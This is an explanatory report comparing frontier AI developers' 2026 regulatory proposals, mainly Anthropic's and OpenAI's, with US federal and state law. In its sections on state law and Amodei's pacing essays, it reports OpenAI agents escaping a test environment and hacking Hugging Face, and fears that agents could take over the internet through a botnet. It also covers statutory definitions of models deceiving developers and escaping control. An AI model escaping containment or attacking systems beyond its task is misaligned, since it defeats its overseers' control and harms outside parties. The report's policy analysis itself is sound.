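# How far AI developers' proposals for regulation exceed US federal policy, and what the gap shows about political feasibility

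## What does it mean for a proposal to go beyond federal policy?

In 2026, several of the companies that build the most capable AI models published proposals for binding federal rules on their own products. The United States then had no federal law on the safety of such models. On 10 June, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released an essay and a draft regulatory framework. He called for mandatory testing of advanced models and a legal power to block or reverse the release of those that fail. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that Anthropic's ideas went "far beyond anything currently under serious consideration in Washington".

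Axios was judging one week in June, and events before and after it make that judgment less clear-cut. Six days earlier, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft bill that would require large developers to hire licensed outside auditors. Two days afterwards, the federal government used export controls to bar non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington research institute CSIS. By mid-September, the bills that Roll Call surveyed in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) included one that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown. Whether any of this counts as "serious consideration" depends on how the term is defined, since a bill can sit in Congress for months with no prospect of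 a vote. Axios was also judging Anthropic's economic ideas, such as wage insurance, so part of the gap it described had nothing to do with model safety.

### Frontier models and how the law counts compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output, and every adjustment requires arithmetic. Each arithmetic step is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The usual threshold in American law is 10^26 FLOPs, or a hundred trillion trillion.

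Engineers commonly estimate the total number of operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then by six. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. The state laws also count operations from later training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore crossed the threshold. The threshold is a total, not a speed, although FLOPS often means operations per second and CSIS defines the unit that way.

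American legislators took the idea of a training-compute threshold from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023. Training compute is a rough proxy for how powerful a model is. When Anthropic endorsed California's frontier AI bill, it called 10^26 operations an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. The threshold could also end up covering ordinary models if the cost of training keeps falling.

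### The rungs of federal action

Federal AI policies vary widely in how strongly they bind companies. The weakest are voluntary commitments, which carry no penalty of their own if a company breaks them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, relies on voluntary agreements. By June 2026, it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release.

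An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can direct them to use powers Congress has already granted, but it cannot create new duties for private companies without authority from a statute. President Trump's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government early access to their models. An earlier order, from December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

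Agency guidance explains how an agency interprets the law it administers. On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a proposed statement that federal law can override conflicting state rules such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of the administration's instruments in that dispute is a statute.

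In Congress, the least advanced form of a proposal is the discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before the bill gets a number. Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act, which ran to 269 pages (Brooks Pierce, *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), was a discussion draft. An introduced bill has a number and goes to a committee. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. Introduction proves little about support, because any member can introduce a bill.

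Committee approval is better evidence, because members have debated and amended the text and voted to advance it, but it doesn't guarantee that a bill will become law. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar got an AI accountability bill through committee in the previous Congress. In September 2026 they were still working on a successor and had not released its text.

A bill becomes law if both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Bills not enacted by the end of a two-year Congress lapse, and for those pending in December 2026 that deadline is early January 2027. Some proposals discussed as pending have no legislative text yet. Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, but ten days later Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) that the full text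 was still to come.

### Three comparisons under one phrase

"Beyond federal policy" can mean beyond current law, beyond pending bills and orders, or beyond what could win enough votes to take effect. People often confuse these meanings, which give different answers about how far a proposal goes.

Almost any binding proposal goes beyond the federal law now in force. In December 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. Even a federal copy of California's disclosure law would go beyond federal policy in this sense, so the comparison is a poor measure of how ambitious a proposal is. Developers are also subject to some federal law already, even without a statute on frontier AI. Export controls apply to them, as Anthropic found in June, and President Trump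 wrote in September, while arguing that AI needed no new guardrails, that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies.

Pending measures are a better benchmark for telling proposals apart. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the June draft would have required large developers to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and every six months thereafter. It would also have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and let attorneys general seek injunctions. Amodei's call for outside auditing therefore had a counterpart in Congress on the day he published it, though his call for a power over release had a much weaker one.

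Any judgment about which proposals could win enough votes is a forecast, and it can change even if the proposals don't. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-regulate", while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, rejected a light-touch approach. Roll Call found no bill with a critical mass of support. Seven weeks later, voters gave Democrats both chambers, with a 56–44 majority in the Senate according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), though Trump kept the veto.

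Whether a proposal for mandatory audits goes beyond federal policy depends on what counts as federal policy. Federal law doesn't require audits, but the June draft does, and Illinois has already enacted a version of the requirement. These facts don't establish whether Congress would pass one.

A bill can add to federal law while loosening the requirements developers face under state law. The June draft would have required developers to report a serious safety incident within 15 days, and it would have suspended for three years any state law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. New York and Illinois set a limit of 72 hours, so developers covered by those laws would probably have had longer to report if Congress had passed the draft unchanged.

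For this reason a single scale from weak to strict misleads, and proposals need comparing provision by provision. Nine matters recur:

- Coverage: which models and which companies fall under the rules.
- Testing: whether the developer, a government office or an independent evaluator examines the model.
- Blocking authority: who, if anyone, has a legal power to stop, delay or reverse a model's release or use.
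- Reporting: what a developer must disclose, to whom and how fast.
- Penalties: what a violation costs, and who can impose the cost.
- Internal deployment: whether the rules reach a developer's use of its own model inside the company.
- Security: how a developer must protect model weights from theft.
- State law: whether a federal rule displaces state rules (preemption) or sets a minimum that states may exceed (a federal floor).
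- Liability: who can sue over harm, and under what law.

### What California, New York and Illinois already require

The existing binding rules for frontier developers come from three states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first such law in the country (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

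All three use the 10^26 threshold and reserve their heavier duties for a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They also all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

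| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | Early July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Outside scrutiny | Developer discloses how far it used third-party evaluators | Same as California | Annual independent audit |
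| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Risk summaries on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Same, if the state agrees to the schedule | Same, if the state agrees to the schedule |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fines | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day for failure to register | Same as New York |

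The central duty is the same everywhere. A large developer must write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its model weights and manages internal use of its models. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows a fine if a developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This makes the company's commitments enforceable, but the company writes them and can revise them if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law also requires a developer to describe its security practices but sets no standard for them.

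New York goes further on administration. Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and approval does not depend on whether the model is safe, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. A new office in the Department of Financial Services runs the scheme and can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so developers' duties could grow without another vote of the legislature. The state opened its registration portal in November 2026, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

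The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is distinctive for its audit. It bars any financial interest between auditor and developer, except a fee that cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks the developer's internal controls and its compliance with its own framework and disclosure duties, but need not decide whether the framework is good enough. The June draft in Congress included that judgment in the audit, so on this point it went beyond Illinois, the strictest state.

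None of the three statutes lets an official block a model because it is dangerous, so Amodei's request for blocking authority went beyond state law as well as federal law. The fines are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for larger developers.

The reporting duties also have a high threshold. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape that hurt nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage would qualify only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test meant to provoke it would not count.

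Older, more general law can reach further. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which carries penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Bonta also wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the conduct, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. If the court sides with the state, one developer would have a legal duty to test its models securely, which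 none of the three frontier statutes states explicitly.

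## What has Anthropic asked Congress to enact?

In 2025, Anthropic wanted a law requiring developers to publish their safety practices. By 30 November 2026, Amodei was calling for the government to have the power to stop a developer from training a dangerous model. But six weeks earlier, Politico had revealed that Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill that would have given the government a much narrower power and overridden parts of several state laws.

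### From disclosure to mandatory testing

In his 10 June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic had previously supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and had argued for a federal transparency standard. He classes the state laws as transparency legislation, although the Illinois law also requires an annual audit.

Anthropic stopped at disclosure because it was uncertain what else to ask for. In 2023 and 2024 it believed that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon or might act dangerously on its own, but it was unclear what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. An early, detailed law could have burdened developers with useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure would give legislators evidence for writing a more precise law later. As recently as January 2026, Amodei described transparency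 legislation as "the right place to start" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

In comments to the Trump administration in March 2025, quoted in Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*, Anthropic wrote that developers should have to test their systems if evidence emerged of critical national security risks. Amodei argued in June 2026 that such evidence had emerged. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose capabilities, he wrote, could be used to disrupt the financial sector and critical infrastructure. He thought biological risks might soon follow. On this account, Anthropic's June proposals applied the policy it had set out in 2025, though the company itself decided when the condition had been met.

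Amodei wanted the government to test and audit frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration tests and audits aircraft. He added that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules than he was proposing.

### The June framework

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published alongside the essay, would cover developers that trained models with more than 10^25 FLOPs and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the three state laws. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would exceed it, at 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. Such a laboratory escapes the heavier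 state duties because those depend on revenue.

Anthropic's proposal would require covered developers to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could speed up any of the other three. Anthropic kept California's definition of catastrophic risk but changed the list of causes, leaving out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and adding automated research.

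Much of the rest builds on state law. Developers would publish a safety framework and follow it, name the executive responsible, and certify compliance every year. When releasing a substantially more capable model, they would also publish a system card, a document on the model's abilities and test results. The larger addition is a risk report at least every six months, covering all the models a developer offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. Anthropic's standard for these reports is that someone who reads only the public version should reach a similar view of the overall risk to someone with all the company's information.

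The framework's incident-reporting requirements are weaker than those in some state laws. It would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three states also require developers to report imminent dangers within 24 hours, which the framework does not.

Starting within six months of enactment, each developer would regularly engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the most capable models and question staff. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions about risk. The review Anthropic proposes would go further than an Illinois audit, which checks whether a company has kept its own promises, because the evaluator would also judge whether the company had assessed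 the risk correctly.

A developer that chooses its own evaluator may choose a lenient one. Anthropic acknowledged this problem and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases. The government or a common industry fund could pay for the evaluators. Anthropic described a government licence for evaluators as something to explore, and it hoped that an agency would eventually be able to do the evaluations itself.

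The security provisions also go further than state law, which requires developers to describe their protections but sets no standard for them. Under the framework, a developer would have to maintain a program that protects its weights and training systems against outsiders and its own staff. It would also have to hire or assign people to attack those defenses regularly, and tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses the testers found. Anthropic set out the principle that protection should match the consequences of a theft, but no technical standard.

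Fines would rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue. The framework doesn't specify a rate, but almost any percentage would exceed the state maximums. At a hypothetical rate of 1 percent, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would owe $100 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in New York.

### How the government could block a model

Anthropic's framework is less definite about the power to block dangerous models than about anything else it covers. Amodei's essay plainly called for that power. The framework also states that some such power should eventually exist, but it offers "a range of options" and allows that policymakers might start with a lighter version.

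In the main option, an agency reviews the developer's reports and the independent evaluation. It can act if it finds one of four failures:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from a deployed model, even with its safeguards working.

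The agency could then seek fines or bar the developer from deploying more covered models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could make the developer restrict a model already in use, though none of these remedies would stop a training run.

Anthropic paired these powers with protections against their abuse. Congress could make the agency go to court for every remedy, with a faster route for emergencies. It could let the agency act only on the four listed failures, not on its own view of the risk. It could also require the agency to treat equally capable models the same way, and give developers a quick appeal.

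Under the second of these protections, the agency would have no grounds to intervene if government scientists believed a model could help someone build a biological weapon but the developer and a properly qualified evaluator both disagreed. The outcome would depend heavily on the quality of the evaluator, so the unsettled question of licensing has practical consequences.

In the second half of the framework, Anthropic asks for public spending and new rules outside the AI industry. The proposals cover screening synthetic DNA orders, stockpiling reusable respirators, fixing software flaws faster, and supporting water utilities and hospitals that cannot afford good cyber defenses. These measures would help against attacks from any source, whether or not Congress regulates developers.

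Amodei's essay also made economic proposals, which Anthropic set out in a separate framework on job displacement. He wanted better government data on AI's effects on work and incentives to keep people employed, including wage insurance (payments to people who have to take lower-paid jobs), tax breaks for employers that avoid layoffs, and training grants. He thought long-term income support would probably be necessary if AI permanently reduced demand for labor, and suggested funding a universal basic income by taxing relevant companies or raising capital gains taxes.

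### The case for a slower pace

By September, Amodei (2026) thought that testing finished models was no longer enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that developers had to slow down improvements in their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because models were increasingly helping to build their successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

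The essay proposed that developers host outside evaluators permanently, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek similar limits with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting evaluators. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings merely because they were unfavorable.

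Amodei addressed most of his proposals to other companies and to the executive branch. Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so he wanted the government to grant an exemption. He did call on governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. But in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that passing laws takes time and that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime.

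### The October draft bill

The draft bill that Anthropic was showing to Congress that autumn contained little of this. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and Anthropic confirmed that day that it was circulating the text, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that policymakers had wanted to see its framework as a bill. He added that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices, and that the ideas on pacing were too new to put into legislative language. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

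Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. To have the model suspended, Commerce would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, DC.

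The judge could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale set in the state laws (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Automated research, the fourth risk in the June framework, was no longer a ground for stopping a model.

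The word "imminent" narrowed the power most. In the June framework, an imminent catastrophe was a reason to let the agency act before a court had ruled. In October, imminence became a condition for stopping a model at all. If an evaluator concluded that a model gives real help to bioterrorists and that someone will probably use it within a year or two, a judge could reasonably find that this risk, though serious and foreseeable, isn't imminent. Even the botnet that Amodei had warned about in September was, by his own estimate, six to 12 months away.

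The draft also made it harder to suspend a model in court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how a suspension might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model.

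Cimino defended the court's role, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. He compared it to the emergency orders that judges already issue over workplace and chemical hazards. He also accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. thezvi rejected the comparison, saying that workplace and chemical hazards are ordinary dangers, while some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone.

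No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The clause covered the kind of action the federal government had just taken in June, when it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Cimino said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. That is hard to reconcile with the ban as CNA describes it, and a court might have had to decide which prevailed.

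Parts of the draft went further than the June text. It would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model, and require developers to report a model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems. Cimino described both provisions as responses to the summer's incidents. Hashim, otherwise a severe critic, approved of the provisions on security and automated research. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, who credited Anthropic with giving evaluators a continuing role and better access to information. Bullock still judged the draft weaker in key respects than the FRONTIER Act.

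A company spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework, according to *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (Mother Jones, 2026). This is only partly right. The June options did include enforcement through a court. But the framework would also have let the government act, without proof of imminent disaster, against a developer that skipped its evaluation or hired an unqualified evaluator. It also envisaged some official check on evaluators' qualifications. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 20 October that, after several days of criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

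### The November principles

On 30 November, Amodei published five principles that he thought any effective federal law should contain. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls them "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". They do not include statutory text.

State laws tie their main risk assessment duties to a model's release, but Amodei wanted developers to assess the risks earlier, whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally. A model can be stolen or escape before its release. Developers would also have to disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.

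Testing by a government agency or a licensed third party would be mandatory. Amodei said the government should be able to block releases, as well as internal training and use, that "present an unacceptable risk to the public" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He wanted a well-defined administrative process to guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

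| | June framework | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for blocking | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Imminent risk of catastrophic harm | Unacceptable public risk, or capabilities that outrun safeguards |
| Who decides | An agency or a court | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The government, through a defined process |
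| What it can stop | Deployment | Release and internal use; also development, on Calvin's reading | Release, training and internal use |
| Check on evaluators | Licences, standards or ratings, all optional | Registration and self-certification | Government testing or licensed evaluators |

The November position is the broadest of the three but also the least precise. It does not define "unacceptable," and the October draft showed how much can depend on one adjective when lawyers turn a principle into a bill.

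Developers would also have to give evaluators roughly the access that employees have, as Anthropic had promised in September to do voluntarily. Amodei compares these evaluators to bank supervisors who work inside the institutions they oversee. Working on site would let them check whether staff follow the company's safety rules from day to day, which they could not do if they came every six months to see a finished model and a prepared report.

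The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A new model with significantly greater capabilities could not help improve later models until a waiting period had passed, which Amodei suggested should be 60 to 90 days. The responsible agency could extend the wait, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) mentions narrow exceptions for safety work. The delay would give human researchers time to study each model before it helped improve the next.

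A waiting period limits how many generations of models can follow one another in a year. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow about six and a 90-day wait about four. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait on its own models, which would allow 26. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* notes that this is much shorter than the period Amodei wants in law, though he said the company might lengthen it. A wait also would not limit how much each generation improves on the last, or stop researchers from using older models in the meantime. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, called the proposed periods "too fast" and said they would let the industry come dangerously close to full self-improvement, according to Common Dreams.

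The last principle addresses how far capabilities can advance at each step. In September, Amodei had considered slowing frontier development either by limiting the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities or by blocking models that reach a given level of capability without matching safety and security. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Amodei now preferred the second option because it gives companies a reason to make models safer as well as slowing development. An agency would set the thresholds. Parekh describes the testing and pacing principles together as close to a licence to train, since the agency could stop a training run without showing that harm was imminent.

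Such thresholds require someone to measure how dangerous a model is, perhaps before it exists. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued on the day the essay was published that nobody can do this reliably. In their view, case-by-case approval could give companies an official endorsement to continue dangerous work. Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators partly answers this objection because it would give regulators better information, but even evaluators inside a company may be unable to predict a model's capabilities.

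Amodei also asked Congress to pass three existing bills on technology exports to China: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Infocom reports that he wanted lawmakers to attach them to the annual defense bill. He argued that slowing down safely requires export controls, because a larger American lead would give developers more time to be careful.

### Three positions on state law

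In June, Anthropic opposed federal preemption of state rules unless Congress enacted a regime at least as strong as "the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, Anthropic wanted federal law to displace state rules only on specific matters such as catastrophic-risk testing, the licensing of evaluators and closely related reporting. States would keep their other rules, injured people could still sue under state law, and complying with federal rules would not give a developer immunity. Sunil (2026) reported this in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* as an appeal to Congress to leave state regulation alone until it had passed a rigorous law.

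The October draft would have overridden state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Those subjects were close to the ones Anthropic had named in June, and the draft left child protection, whistleblower laws and common-law liability to the states. But it did not meet Anthropic's June condition for preemption, because it relied on self-certified evaluators and a power to block only imminent catastrophes, which fell well short of the strongest measures in the framework. Within days, Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argued that by Anthropic's own standard the bill should not have preempted state law at all.

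The draft also went beyond the subjects named in June. Hashim and Calvin both read it as preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Eight states were then asking a court to halt OpenAI's testing of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards, and the draft could have blocked such an order. Cimino conceded that the preemption language needed changing to match the framework's intent. He said Anthropic wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut its models down. He said the draft had included preemption because some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that left states free to add their own.

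By 30 November Amodei wanted a federal law to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes this passage and Amodei's view that compliance should not protect companies from liability. This favors the states more than the June position, under which a strong enough federal law could have replaced their rules on testing and reporting. Trahan had made a similar move 11 days earlier with a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would let more protective state laws stand, Broadband Breakfast reports, so on this point Amodei was catching up with a leading bill in Congress. His qualifiers, "primarily" and "most areas", still leave room for some preemption.

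The three positions are therefore inconsistent. The June and November positions both favor state authority by default, but they differ on what should happen once a strong federal law exists. The October draft, the only one of the three written as a bill, conflicts with both.

Amodei pledged to make enacting as much of the five principles as possible one of his top priorities, with states largely free to adopt stronger protections. Bullock agreed with many of the principles, but replied that the October draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it contained none of what the essay described. He doubted that the draft had been an honest mistake. He proposed that someone write the strong bill Amodei had outlined, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it would support that bill.

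## What have OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers asked for?

OpenAI published its plan for a federal law on 2 June 2026, eight days before Anthropic's framework. The two companies wanted many of the same duties, but OpenAI wanted developers to keep the final decision on whether to release a model. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a private standards body. Its tests would start as voluntary and could become a condition of selling a model in the United States.

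### OpenAI's federal blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a starting point for national law. The company uses the term "reverse federalism" for this approach, in which states work out common rules and Congress then adopts them nationally. Developers would have to test their models for cyber risks, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for loss of control, and for progress toward recursive self-improvement. They would also have to publish safety frameworks, hire an outside auditor every year, report critical safety incidents, and protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders, and they would be barred from retaliating against whistleblowers.

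Most of these duties already exist in at least one of the three states. The main addition is federal testing. OpenAI wanted Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. Once CAISI had the expertise, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not stop the release. The developer would publish the findings, explain its response and make its own decision.

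Congress would also set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, each evaluation takes that long, and CAISI can run only two at once. If five developers submitted models in the same week, three could release theirs a month later without a federal test result.

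*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, identifies this rule as the plan's central weakness because the evaluation would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should bring a short extension instead of automatic permission. She accepts there is a real case against letting one government office veto a release. But neither publishing a warning nor suing afterwards would prevent the disaster.

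OpenAI also recognized that tests before release reveal little about models a company uses only internally. It therefore proposed that private organizations certified by CAISI periodically assess developers above certain capability thresholds. The assessments would cover internal deployment, security, monitoring and progress toward recursive self-improvement. Federal agencies would also stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognized safety evaluation, which would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate.

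### Preemption and the missing measurements

OpenAI wanted Congress to override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" once the company's federal framework was in place. States would still control subjects such as youth protection, electricity and AI education. Khan found that OpenAI had specified this preemption "far more fully" than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan depends on.

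OpenAI wrote that recursive self-improvement might become the defining safety issue of the coming decade, but that policymakers have no reliable way to measure it. CAISI would have to develop the measurements, partly with the companies it would be measuring. The plan does not define "severe risk", although the duty to evaluate models and the whistleblower protections both rely on the term. It also sets no threshold for the "most capable" models. Such gaps can last for years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and Khan notes that four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

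If Congress cancelled the state laws at once and CAISI took three years to build its tests, developers would face weaker rules in the meantime than they do now. OpenAI's condition that the federal framework be "in place" first only partly solves this, because a statute can be in place long before the office it relies on can do its job. Congress could avoid the problem by keeping state laws in force until CAISI's tests were running. The preemption clause is also far from settled, since Khan expects years of litigation over which state laws address the "same" risks. Her comparison is still fair, because a legislator could turn OpenAI's requests on state law into a bill much more easily than its requests on testing.

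She also questions the need for private assessors. Governments usually certify outside assessors when there are too many products for officials to check, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff might be able to start sooner and would not depend on fees from the companies they assess.

### How OpenAI's position hardened

OpenAI's June plan required reports on incidents involving deployed models. An escape from a test environment, like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack in July, might not have qualified. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer proposed broader requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Developers would have to notify any organization whose security their models had breached during development or evaluation, and monitor their models for misaligned behavior, meaning conduct that violates people's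 intentions.

Lehane urged Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned and said OpenAI would support serious bills even if it would have written them differently. He also endorsed four California bills, some of which the company had previously declined to back, as something to build on until Congress acted. Two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern independent assessors and auditors of AI systems, and a federal law based on OpenAI's June proposal might later displace both. He opposed using safety law to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

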